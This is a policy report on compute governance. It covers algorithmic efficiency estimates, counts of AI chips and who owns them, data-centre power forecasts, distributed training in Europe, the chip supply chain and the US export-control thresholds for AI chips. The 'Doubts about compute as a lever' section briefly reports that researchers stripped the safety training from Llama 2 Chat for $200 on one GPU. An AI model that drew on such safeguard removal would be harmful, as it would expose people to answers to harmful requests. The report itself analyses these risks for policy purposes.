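In an early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Moore's law would have brought an 11-fold gain from hardware over the same period. For language models, the usual estimate became a threefold drop in required compute each year.

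Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They first combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k shows how much capability extra compute buys and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share their algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

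exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This number is very uncertain. The estimate of k depends on only twelve models, and the plausible range for the yearly gain runs from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to a factor of 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they estimated a ninefold yearly gain.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates an even higher rate, 16-fold to 60-fold per year. It includes post-training, which the threefold estimate leaves out, and looks at the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level, which is close to what a regulator wants to know about access. But the method is sensitive to its starting points. If the first model to reach a level wasted a lot of compute, the next one makes progress look faster than it was.

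An average may also overstate small developers' gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale, and suggests that some advances help only at that scale. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. A developer with a hundred chips may therefore see much less than a sixfold gain.

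### Delaying access and denying it

The table shows how the compute needed for a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would change over three years if the sixfold estimate is correct and chips do not improve. The figures are based on H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation and a training run of 90 days.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the capability | H100s needed | What a run of 10^27 FLOP is worth in today's FLOP |
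|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,500 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 3.6 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 2.2 × 10^29 |

The second and third columns show the access effect, and the last column shows the performance effect. The result depends heavily on the yearly gain. After three years, the capability would still require about 1,200 H100s if the gain were threefold a year, but only eight, which fit in one server, if it were 16-fold.

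The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much time a restriction buys. If a government holds a rival to a fraction 1/r of the leader's compute, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

delay in years = log(r) ÷ log(g)

With a sixfold annual gain, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after about 1.3 years, and a rival with a hundredth after about 2.6. With a threefold annual gain, the delays are about 2.1 and 4.2 years. This assumes that the rival has equally good algorithms and trains its own model. If its algorithms are worse, the delay is longer, and if it steals the leader's weights, there may be no delay.

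A delay of a year or two can be useful if people spend it preparing. Developers could test their models for dangerous abilities and warn the government, and companies could use the best models to find and fix holes in their software before weaker models can exploit them. Biological threats may be harder to defend against, because a better model may not find a cure for a disease that a slightly worse one helped create. Pilz and colleagues suggest addressing these threats by controlling laboratory equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

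But to keep the capability in the table permanently out of reach, a regulator would have to monitor every group of 32,500 H100s today and every group of 150 in three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), using the lower threefold estimate, also concludes that the amount of compute monitored must either grow over time or be large from the start. Monitoring would have to extend beyond a few very large companies to universities and small firms, and perhaps eventually to people's homes.

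A government has an easier task if it only wants to oversee the most capable models. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will come from a few developers with very large clusters. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

### Privacy, economic cost and power

Sastry and colleagues discuss at length the harm that compute governance could do. Nearly everything people do now involves a computer, so records of computation can reveal a great deal about them. Companies also have secrets to protect. Heim's example in the interview was Netflix, which runs on Amazon's computers although Amazon has a competing video service. Netflix can accept this because Amazon doesn't see what it is doing. Requiring cloud companies to look more closely would weaken that trust, and every report to a regulator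 could leak.

The economic worry is that regulation could slow digital businesses, which have grown quickly partly because nobody needed permission to start one. A rule that covers only a few companies today could cover much of the industry later, as ordinary uses of AI need more compute.

The most basic concern is the power held by an authority that decides who may use large amounts of compute, since the economy and politics increasingly depend on it. Companies could try to turn the authority's rules against competitors, and a government could use them against its opponents. A remote switch for turning chips off would also be a target for hackers. Sastry and colleagues cite the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as critics who raise such dangers. Heim and colleagues concede that "some things are better ungoverned".

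The 2024 paper proposes five guardrails:

- Leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips alone. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced.
- Collect as little information as possible and protect it well. Identity checks, for example, could apply only to direct buyers of very large amounts of cloud computing.
- Use controls on compute only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Fines and lawsuits can deal with the rest.
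- Review the lists of controlled chips and the compute thresholds at least once a year.
- Limit the regulator's powers by law, with judicial review, public reports and protection for whistleblowers.

These guardrails are sensible, and the first, which exempts small clusters, does the most to protect ordinary people. In early 2024, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost at least $100 million in the cloud, far more than any individual or university laboratory could afford. But the exemption conflicts with any attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of people's hands permanently. If small clusters stay exempt while costs fall, their users will be able to develop more and more dangerous capabilities. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and say that society will have to use the compute it can govern to build defences against what others do with the rest. A government that isn't satisfied with that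 answer would have to give up the exemption.

### Doubts about compute as a lever

Some dangerous models don't need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and a model of similar size might help someone design a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 order therefore set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a threshold that low also covers a lot of harmless research.

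Rules about large clusters also would not stop people from cheaply changing a model after training. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The altered model then answered most harmful requests.

Compute governance may also become less effective over time. Sastry and colleagues cite Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, on the possibility that scaling will stop being effective. The largest developers would then lose their lead, and overseeing them would achieve less. Training may also become possible across many small sites, which would make it harder to detect. Countries that can't buy chips also have a strong reason to learn to make their own.

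Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim in 2023, raised a simpler objection, that the approach won't last. He asked when someone could train a model as good as GPT-4 for about $100,000, a thousandth of its reported cost. Heim assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every year and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, which gave him an estimate of seven or eight years. He thought it would probably take longer, because new ideas might get harder to find, developers had stopped publishing their methods, and the memory on chips was growing more slowly than their speed. Wiblin replied that such obstacles add only a year or two when costs fall exponentially, and put the useful life of compute governance at five to ten years.

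Heim didn't really dispute that it would end. He argued that spending on compute was growing faster than efficiency, so the leaders would keep their advantage for a while, and "it buys us a couple of more years". He mentioned 10, 20 and 30 years without settling on a number. He had also stopped thinking of compute governance as a complete solution. In the interview he described it as a tool for other policies, and said somebody else has to decide what happens when a developer crosses a threshold.

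Heim's timetable looks slow compared with the later estimates. If each year brings a sixfold gain from algorithms and chips that offer 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, the cost falls a thousandfold in less than three and a half years.

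## How much compute exists, who owns it and what power it needs

A government that wants to oversee large clusters first has to know how many AI chips exist and who has them. No public register lists them, and companies have commercial reasons not to disclose how many they have. Researchers therefore use indirect evidence to estimate the number of chips, and each kind of evidence has its own errors.

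### Counting chips from outside

The broadest method starts with what chip makers tell investors. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware for data centres rose from $11.3 billion in its 2023 financial year to $102.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI splits such revenue among chip models, using comments from the company's earnings calls, and then divides by price:

chips sold = revenue from a model ÷ average price of that model

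This counts chips sold, not chips in use. Nvidia often sells to a server assembler, so weeks or months can pass before the final owner switches the chips on. The count excludes Nvidia's unsold stock.

To estimate who bought the chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that a handful of very large customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's reported investment. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11 per cent for 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have meant that a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing investment went to Nvidia, which seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13 per cent. This adjustment is sensible but still a judgement. The comparison is less reliable for Google and Amazon because both also design their own chips, and Amazon's investment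 includes warehouses.

Electricity provides a separate estimate. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, calculate a site's peak demand like this:

power = power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the other hardware, such as ordinary processors and network switches. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the power that enters the building divided by the power that reaches the computers, and for AI data centres in 2025 it was about 1.10. The rest goes mainly to cooling. xAI's Colossus in Memphis had 200,000 chips of about 700 watts each in March 2025:

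200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts (MW)

The same formula can estimate how many chips a given amount of power could run. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, could run about 640,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so researchers have to guess which chips a company uses. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

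For a single site, researchers can also use satellite images, permits and power contracts. An image shows the size of the buildings and the cooling equipment outside them, which has to remove about as much heat as the computers draw in power. Permits often list generators, and a contract with a utility shows how much power the owner has reserved. But cooling equipment doesn't reveal which chips are inside, a permit describes what the owner is allowed to build, and a contract may reserve power for buildings that don't exist yet. Such evidence can easily overstate what a site can do today, and it leaves out sites that nobody has found.

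According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centres had just over 60 sites in July 2026, finished or under construction. Their capacity was about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, so even a careful search for very large buildings misses most of the world's chips. By 18 November the list had 96 sites, of which 76 were operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

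### From government laboratories to companies

Pilz and colleagues studied how the largest AI supercomputers changed over time. They ran automated web searches for successive 12-day periods, used a language model to identify clusters from more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it was on one campus, could train large models and had at least 1 per cent of the computing power of the most powerful system at the time. About 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 qualified. The growth rates come from the 57 that ranked among the world's top ten when they began operating.

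| | Growth per year | Summit, the leader in 2019 | Colossus, the leader in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5-fold | 3.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| AI chips | 1.6-fold | 28,000 | 200,000 |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 13 MW | 300 MW |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | $200 million | $7 billion |

Speed grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. The energy needed for a given amount of computing fell by about a quarter each year, far too little to stop total power demand from doubling. The cost figures are the weakest because few companies publish what they pay. Pilz and colleagues mostly multiply chip prices by fixed factors for servers, networking and bulk discounts, and expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate 90 per cent of the time.

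Ownership also shifted from the public sector to companies. Summit belonged to the US Department of Energy and served many branches of science. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. The rest had mixed owners. El Capitan, the largest public system, had 22 per cent of the computing power of Colossus. Governments know less about private machines than about their own, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report their largest systems and total capacity.

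The dataset contains only 10 to 20 per cent of the computing power it is meant to cover, and it covers companies unevenly. It includes 43 per cent of Meta's chips, less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs and nothing from Apple. It therefore can't be used to rank companies, and Pilz and colleagues don't try to. The finding that ownership has shifted to the private sector is much more reliable. Companies publicise their machines less than governments do, so the real shift was probably larger than the dataset shows.

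If the trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues think the chips and the money could be found but doubt that one site could get the power. Growth has so far kept up with the trend, which implied a machine of about 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026. The Indiana campus that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic already had roughly that many at the end of 2025.

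### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were running if a chip takes three months to go into service, or 12 million if it takes six.

The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that quarterly sales have grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will slow towards it. The stock may still have reached about 40 million by July 2026. Three-fold yearly growth from 20 million would give 38 million, and the July list of data centres, which covers 12 million, or 27 per cent of the total, implies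 44 million.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. The list of the largest users looks quite different:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
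| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and, at Google, cloud customers. OpenAI may therefore have had less compute than Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it. A law that imposes duties on chip owners would mostly apply to cloud companies, and would affect these two developers only through their suppliers.

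The five developers together probably used less than half of the compute in operation. Epoch AI thinks the rest went to smaller developers, people running freely available models, and other uses such as video generation, biology and social media recommendation systems. Compute use could quickly become more concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their own each year while the total tripled, they would use about 80 per cent of it within five years. Two companies would be much easier to monitor than a whole industry, but they would also be much more powerful.

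### Why two counts differ by a factor of ten

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele give far smaller numbers in RAND Europe's report of July 2026, estimating that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026 and the United States about 1.4 million. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's map of chip imports suggests 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Seventy-two per cent of 20 million is about 14 million, ten times RAND Europe's figure for the United States.

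The delay between sale and use explains only a small part of the difference between the two counts. The rest is probably because they use different methods. Epoch AI starts from revenue, which includes every chip that a company sells, wherever it ends up. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele also give totals for "confirmed and likely planned capacity", which suggests that they add up individual reported sites. The dataset of supercomputers is also compiled this way, and it captures only 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

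RAND Europe's figure can't cover all the compute in the United States, because OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and nearly all of its suppliers' large sites are there. The figure is more useful for comparing regions, since the American and European counts have the same kind of gap. On that basis, the United States has about eleven times as much compute as Europe.

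Even this ratio is biased. Shamir and Negele (2025) used the supercomputer dataset to estimate that the EU has 4.8 per cent of world performance, but warned that the dataset captures government machines better than private ones. Because a larger share of compute is public in Europe than elsewhere, the EU's real share may be lower. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy reach a similar conclusion by comparing data centres in *The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). All the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than Amazon's campus in Indiana.

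### RAND's power forecast and what happened

Pilz, Mahmood and Heim's RAND report of early 2025 estimated that AI data centres could need 10 GW of additional power capacity in 2025, a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, according to RAND's newsletter. For comparison, all of California's power plants had a combined capacity of 86 GW in 2022. The report also projected that the largest training runs could need 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

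The forecast extrapolates exponential growth in the supply of AI chips and calculates how much power they would draw. The ITU gives a total of about 21 GW for 2025. From there, demand would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year until 2027 and 1.7-fold a year after that to reach RAND's later figures. Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference over five years. At 1.4-fold a year, the total in 2030 would be about 113 GW, roughly a third of RAND's figure.

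RAND's forecast for 2025 was quite good. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the 15 million H100-equivalents it had counted by then needed more than 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That figure covers only the chips themselves. A whole data centre draws about twice as much, which brings the total to about 20 GW, roughly what RAND expected. Not all of those chips were running yet. OpenAI's data centres need about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 12 to 16 million in operation would have needed 13 to 18 GW at that rate.

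The figure for 2027 doesn't look too high either. The world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold while its electrical capacity grew threefold, so each gigawatt supported about a third more compute. If the whole industry's efficiency improved by the same amount, its power needs would have grown about 2.25-fold in a year, faster than RAND assumed.

Forecasts for 2030 disagree much more. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the American electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, puts AI's power demand in the United States alone at 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global. If the United States keeps about 72 per cent of the world's compute, 50 GW there means about 70 GW worldwide, around a fifth of RAND's figure. According to Morales (2026), *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the International Energy Agency expects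 demand from AI data centres only to double by 2030 and counts 93 large sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. In RAND's projection, demand grows more than fifteenfold.

The numbers aren't directly comparable, because RAND's is peak capacity, which is higher than a data centre's average consumption. The bigger difference is that RAND assumes chip supply will keep growing exponentially. Epoch AI points out that investment in AI data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that the leading developers could sustain their recent growth for long only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. The 327 GW figure is therefore a better guide to what continued exponential growth would require than to what utilities should build now. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) explains that if a utility plans for too much demand, its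 customers pay for equipment nobody needs, and if it plans for too little, it risks blackouts.

### Sites, equipment and time

RAND's energy researchers have since moved from studying how much power AI needs to studying where that power could come from. In March 2026 RAND published an assessment of 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centres and three retired plants. The researchers scored each on its energy supply, the surrounding energy system, other infrastructure, the environment, and local government and community concerns. Most had moderate potential. OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas was among the best, along with two federal nuclear weapons sites, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. The researchers mainly advise reusing existing infrastructure.

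RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) examines the electrical equipment data centres need. It covers three sources of power: the public grid, generators on the customer's side of the meter, and off-grid "bridge power", which can run a site until a permanent supply arrives. All three depend on equipment with vulnerable supply chains, so a company can't avoid equipment shortages by leaving the grid. More than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, and data centres are only one cause.

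Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW data centre in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life. They estimate that a year's delay would cost it about $550 million, more than the $441 million it would lose if electricity prices doubled. They also estimate that a typical project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Many of their inputs are uncertain because companies keep the figures private, so the order of the countries is more reliable than the exact sums.

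This is why Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend grid reforms over subsidies. They want governments to shorten the queues for grid connections, speed up permits for projects that use clean energy or pay for grid improvements, and let operators plan to use less power when the grid is under strain. RAND's 2025 papers on the American grid cover similar obstacles. But faster approval may be politically difficult. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71 per cent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area.

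### What distributed training could do for Europe

Europe has few chips, and they are scattered. In 2025 Shamir and Negele proposed that the EU aim for a fixed share of the world's AI compute, for example 15 per cent by 2030. A target based on Europe's own past capacity could be met while Europe fell further behind. They also proposed special zones in regions with plenty of energy, such as the Nordic countries and France, where a single authority would have to decide on each project within a set period, perhaps 120 days. The EU's main plan at the time was to build "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun on any of them, while Stargate in Texas had been running an estimated 100,000 newer Nvidia chips since December.

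Andersson Lipcsey and Negele examine distributed training, a set of techniques that let data centres in different places work on one model, as a way around the lack of large sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their corrections after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. In a common form of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many batches. The sites then exchange and average their changes, and all continue from the same updated copy.

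Sites that exchange changes less often can use slower connections. A full set of changes to Llama 3.1 405B would be 810 gigabytes, as large as the model itself, and would take about 16 seconds to send over a link of 400 gigabits per second. That would be far too slow after every batch, which may take only a few seconds, but it hardly matters if the sites exchange changes once an hour. However, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient. Developers already spread some work across sites. According to Pilz and colleagues, Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 on several supercomputers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

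Distributed training would help Europe most with power. Utilities are more willing to promise electricity to several smaller sites than to one that needs several gigawatts, and the sites can wait for power in different national queues at the same time. A network of sites can also shift work away from places where electricity is short. Distributed training would also ease the political problem, because more countries would host a data centre and share the benefits, and non-EU countries could join more easily. The EU's existing supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, could do some of the organising.

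Distributed training can combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier work, but it adds no chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 123,000 H100-equivalents that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count in Europe would need about four months to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train xAI's Grok 4. This assumes that distance causes no losses and that every owner stops all other work, which no government could realistically arrange. The training run would also only match a model from 2025.

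By 2030, confirmed and likely projects would bring Europe to about 3.2 million H100-equivalents and the United States to at least 19.4 million. The ratio of American to European compute would fall from eleven to one to about six to one, but the absolute gap would grow from 1.3 million to more than 16 million. The American minimum is low, since sales data suggest that the country already had about 14 million at the end of 2025. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele attribute Europe's weakness in frontier AI chiefly to a lack of capital, which distributed training doesn't provide.

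Their recommendations are accordingly modest. They want the EU to map spare grid capacity and the fibre links between countries, prepare a list of pre-approved sites, and clarify how data protection and sovereignty rules apply to training data that crosses borders within the EU. These steps are cheap and would also help ordinary data centres.

If distributed training becomes common, analysts would no longer be able to tell how large a model a company can train from the size of its largest single machine. Pilz and colleagues expect that they would have to estimate each company's total compute instead, which is much harder to do from satellite images.

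## The chip supply chain and the definition of a controlled chip

Most AI chips come through the same few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100 but has no chip factory, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips other companies design. TSMC starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer, and other machines etch material away or add more. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells lithography machines that use it. TSMC then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

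A logic die also needs fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Companies such as Taiwan's Foxconn then build the finished chips into servers.

| Step | Dominant company | Main restriction |
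|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Powerful chips need a US export licence |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Dutch and US controls on equipment |
| Wafer production | TSMC (Taiwan) | US rules presume that many advanced chips are controlled |
| HBM | SK Hynix (South Korea) | US controls since December 2024 |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | The same US presumption applies to packagers |
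| Servers | Foxconn (Taiwan) | Servers with controlled chips need a US licence too |

The "foreign direct product" rules extend American law to factories in Taiwan and South Korea. They cover certain goods made abroad with American technology, and practically every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software. The Netherlands and Japan, which also make important chipmaking equipment, have their own controls. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 both countries began to require licences for some less advanced equipment. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added HBM and more chipmaking equipment to the American control list.

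A foundry can't always tell who a chip is really for. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) reports that Huawei, which is under US sanctions, probably used Sophgo as a front company to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips for its Ascend 910B processor. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or someone rebuts the presumption. For example, a packager could rebut it by confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways to rebut the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the options now depend on where the designer and its parent company have their headquarters.

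### What ran short in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, electricity was the most common limit on new AI capacity. By the spring of 2026, the limit was chip production, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100 per cent, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand was about three times what the company could produce.

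A new factory takes two to four years to build, and manufacturers had been cautious. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off a rush for AI chips. They held back because customers had placed duplicate orders after the pandemic to secure chips, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders lost a lot of money. Similar cycles have reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three.

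HBM is scarce partly because it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. When manufacturers switch a production line to HBM, they take much more memory away from phones and laptops than they add for AI. Some memory prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025. Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of demand.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023. The shortage had eased by 2026, but limited packaging capacity reportedly still led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. An AI chip needs a logic die, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips the industry can finish. Wei expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

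### How one buyer's chip displaces another's

CNAS claims that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied buyers. That claim needs some qualification. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) distinguishes between chips that Nvidia already has in stock and chips it has yet to make.

The case that new production displaces other chips is strong. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, carries six stacks of HBM. The newer B200 carries eight stacks of the same type. If the supply of these stacks can't grow, then 100,000 H200s use up the memory for

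100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

A B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as an H200, so the United States would lose about 0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. IFP calls this "unit rivalry" because the two chips need the same part and Nvidia can decide by itself which chip gets it.

Chips can also compete for manufacturing capacity when their parts differ. The H200's logic die is made on an older TSMC process than the newest chips use, but the processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools. IFP calls this "capacity rivalry". It takes longer to affect buyers because TSMC and the memory makers have to change their production plans. Nvidia's behaviour suggests the trade-off is real. When sales to China stalled in March 2026, it reportedly moved TSMC capacity from H200s to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips, which American companies were waiting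 for.

The evidence is weaker for chips in stock. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and quarterly sales of H100s and H200s together had fallen from 791,000 to 23,000 in little more than a year. If no American company wants these chips, selling them to China deprives none of them. But the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so people clearly still wanted to use them. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000, below the American online price of $30,000 to $34,000, and some American companies might have bought them at that price. Only Nvidia's private records could settle whether American companies wanted the unsold chips, and IFP recommends that BIS ask for those records. CNAS's claim therefore fits new production well but is too strong for chips already in stock.

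### Total processing performance

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Its stated aim was to keep China from using them for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded a limit on processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese customers could therefore still buy chips that did arithmetic as fast as the restricted ones.

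In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connections. The test now starts with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The legal text counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, which gives the same result as counting operations directly because each step is two operations. It uses a chip's highest theoretical score and its speed for dense calculations. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more is controlled.

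H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400

Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable. When the H100 uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, its speed doubles but the bit length halves, so its TPP stays the same.

### Performance density

With a limit on TPP alone, a designer could divide a powerful chip into several smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,950, and a customer could connect four of them to get back most of the original's power. BIS therefore added a second measure in 2023:

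performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic die in square millimetres

The area counts only if the die uses a modern transistor design. An H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19. A quarter of the chip would have a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the area, which leaves the density at 19. For data-centre chips the limits work together:

| TPP | Performance density at which controls begin |
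|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | None |

A chip just below 4,800 would have to spread its circuits over more than 3,000 square millimetres to avoid the controls. That is over three times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the chip would be very expensive to make. The rule is somewhat less strict for chips with a density below 5.92, which an exporter may be able to ship after notifying BIS if nobody in the government objects within 25 days.

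Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these limits. Its die is the same size as the H100's, but it has far less usable computing capacity. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the limit of 2,400, and its performance density of about 2.9 is just below the limit of 3.2.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also responds to complaints about the first rule. One commenter had objected that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. It also named nine product categories to replace a vague reference to any other product that performs as well as a controlled chip. Precise limits make the law easier to follow, but they also let chip designers know exactly what they can still sell.

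### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not how fast it can read from memory. This is a serious gap for inference, because the chip has to read all of a model's active parameters from memory to produce one token, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while it does so.

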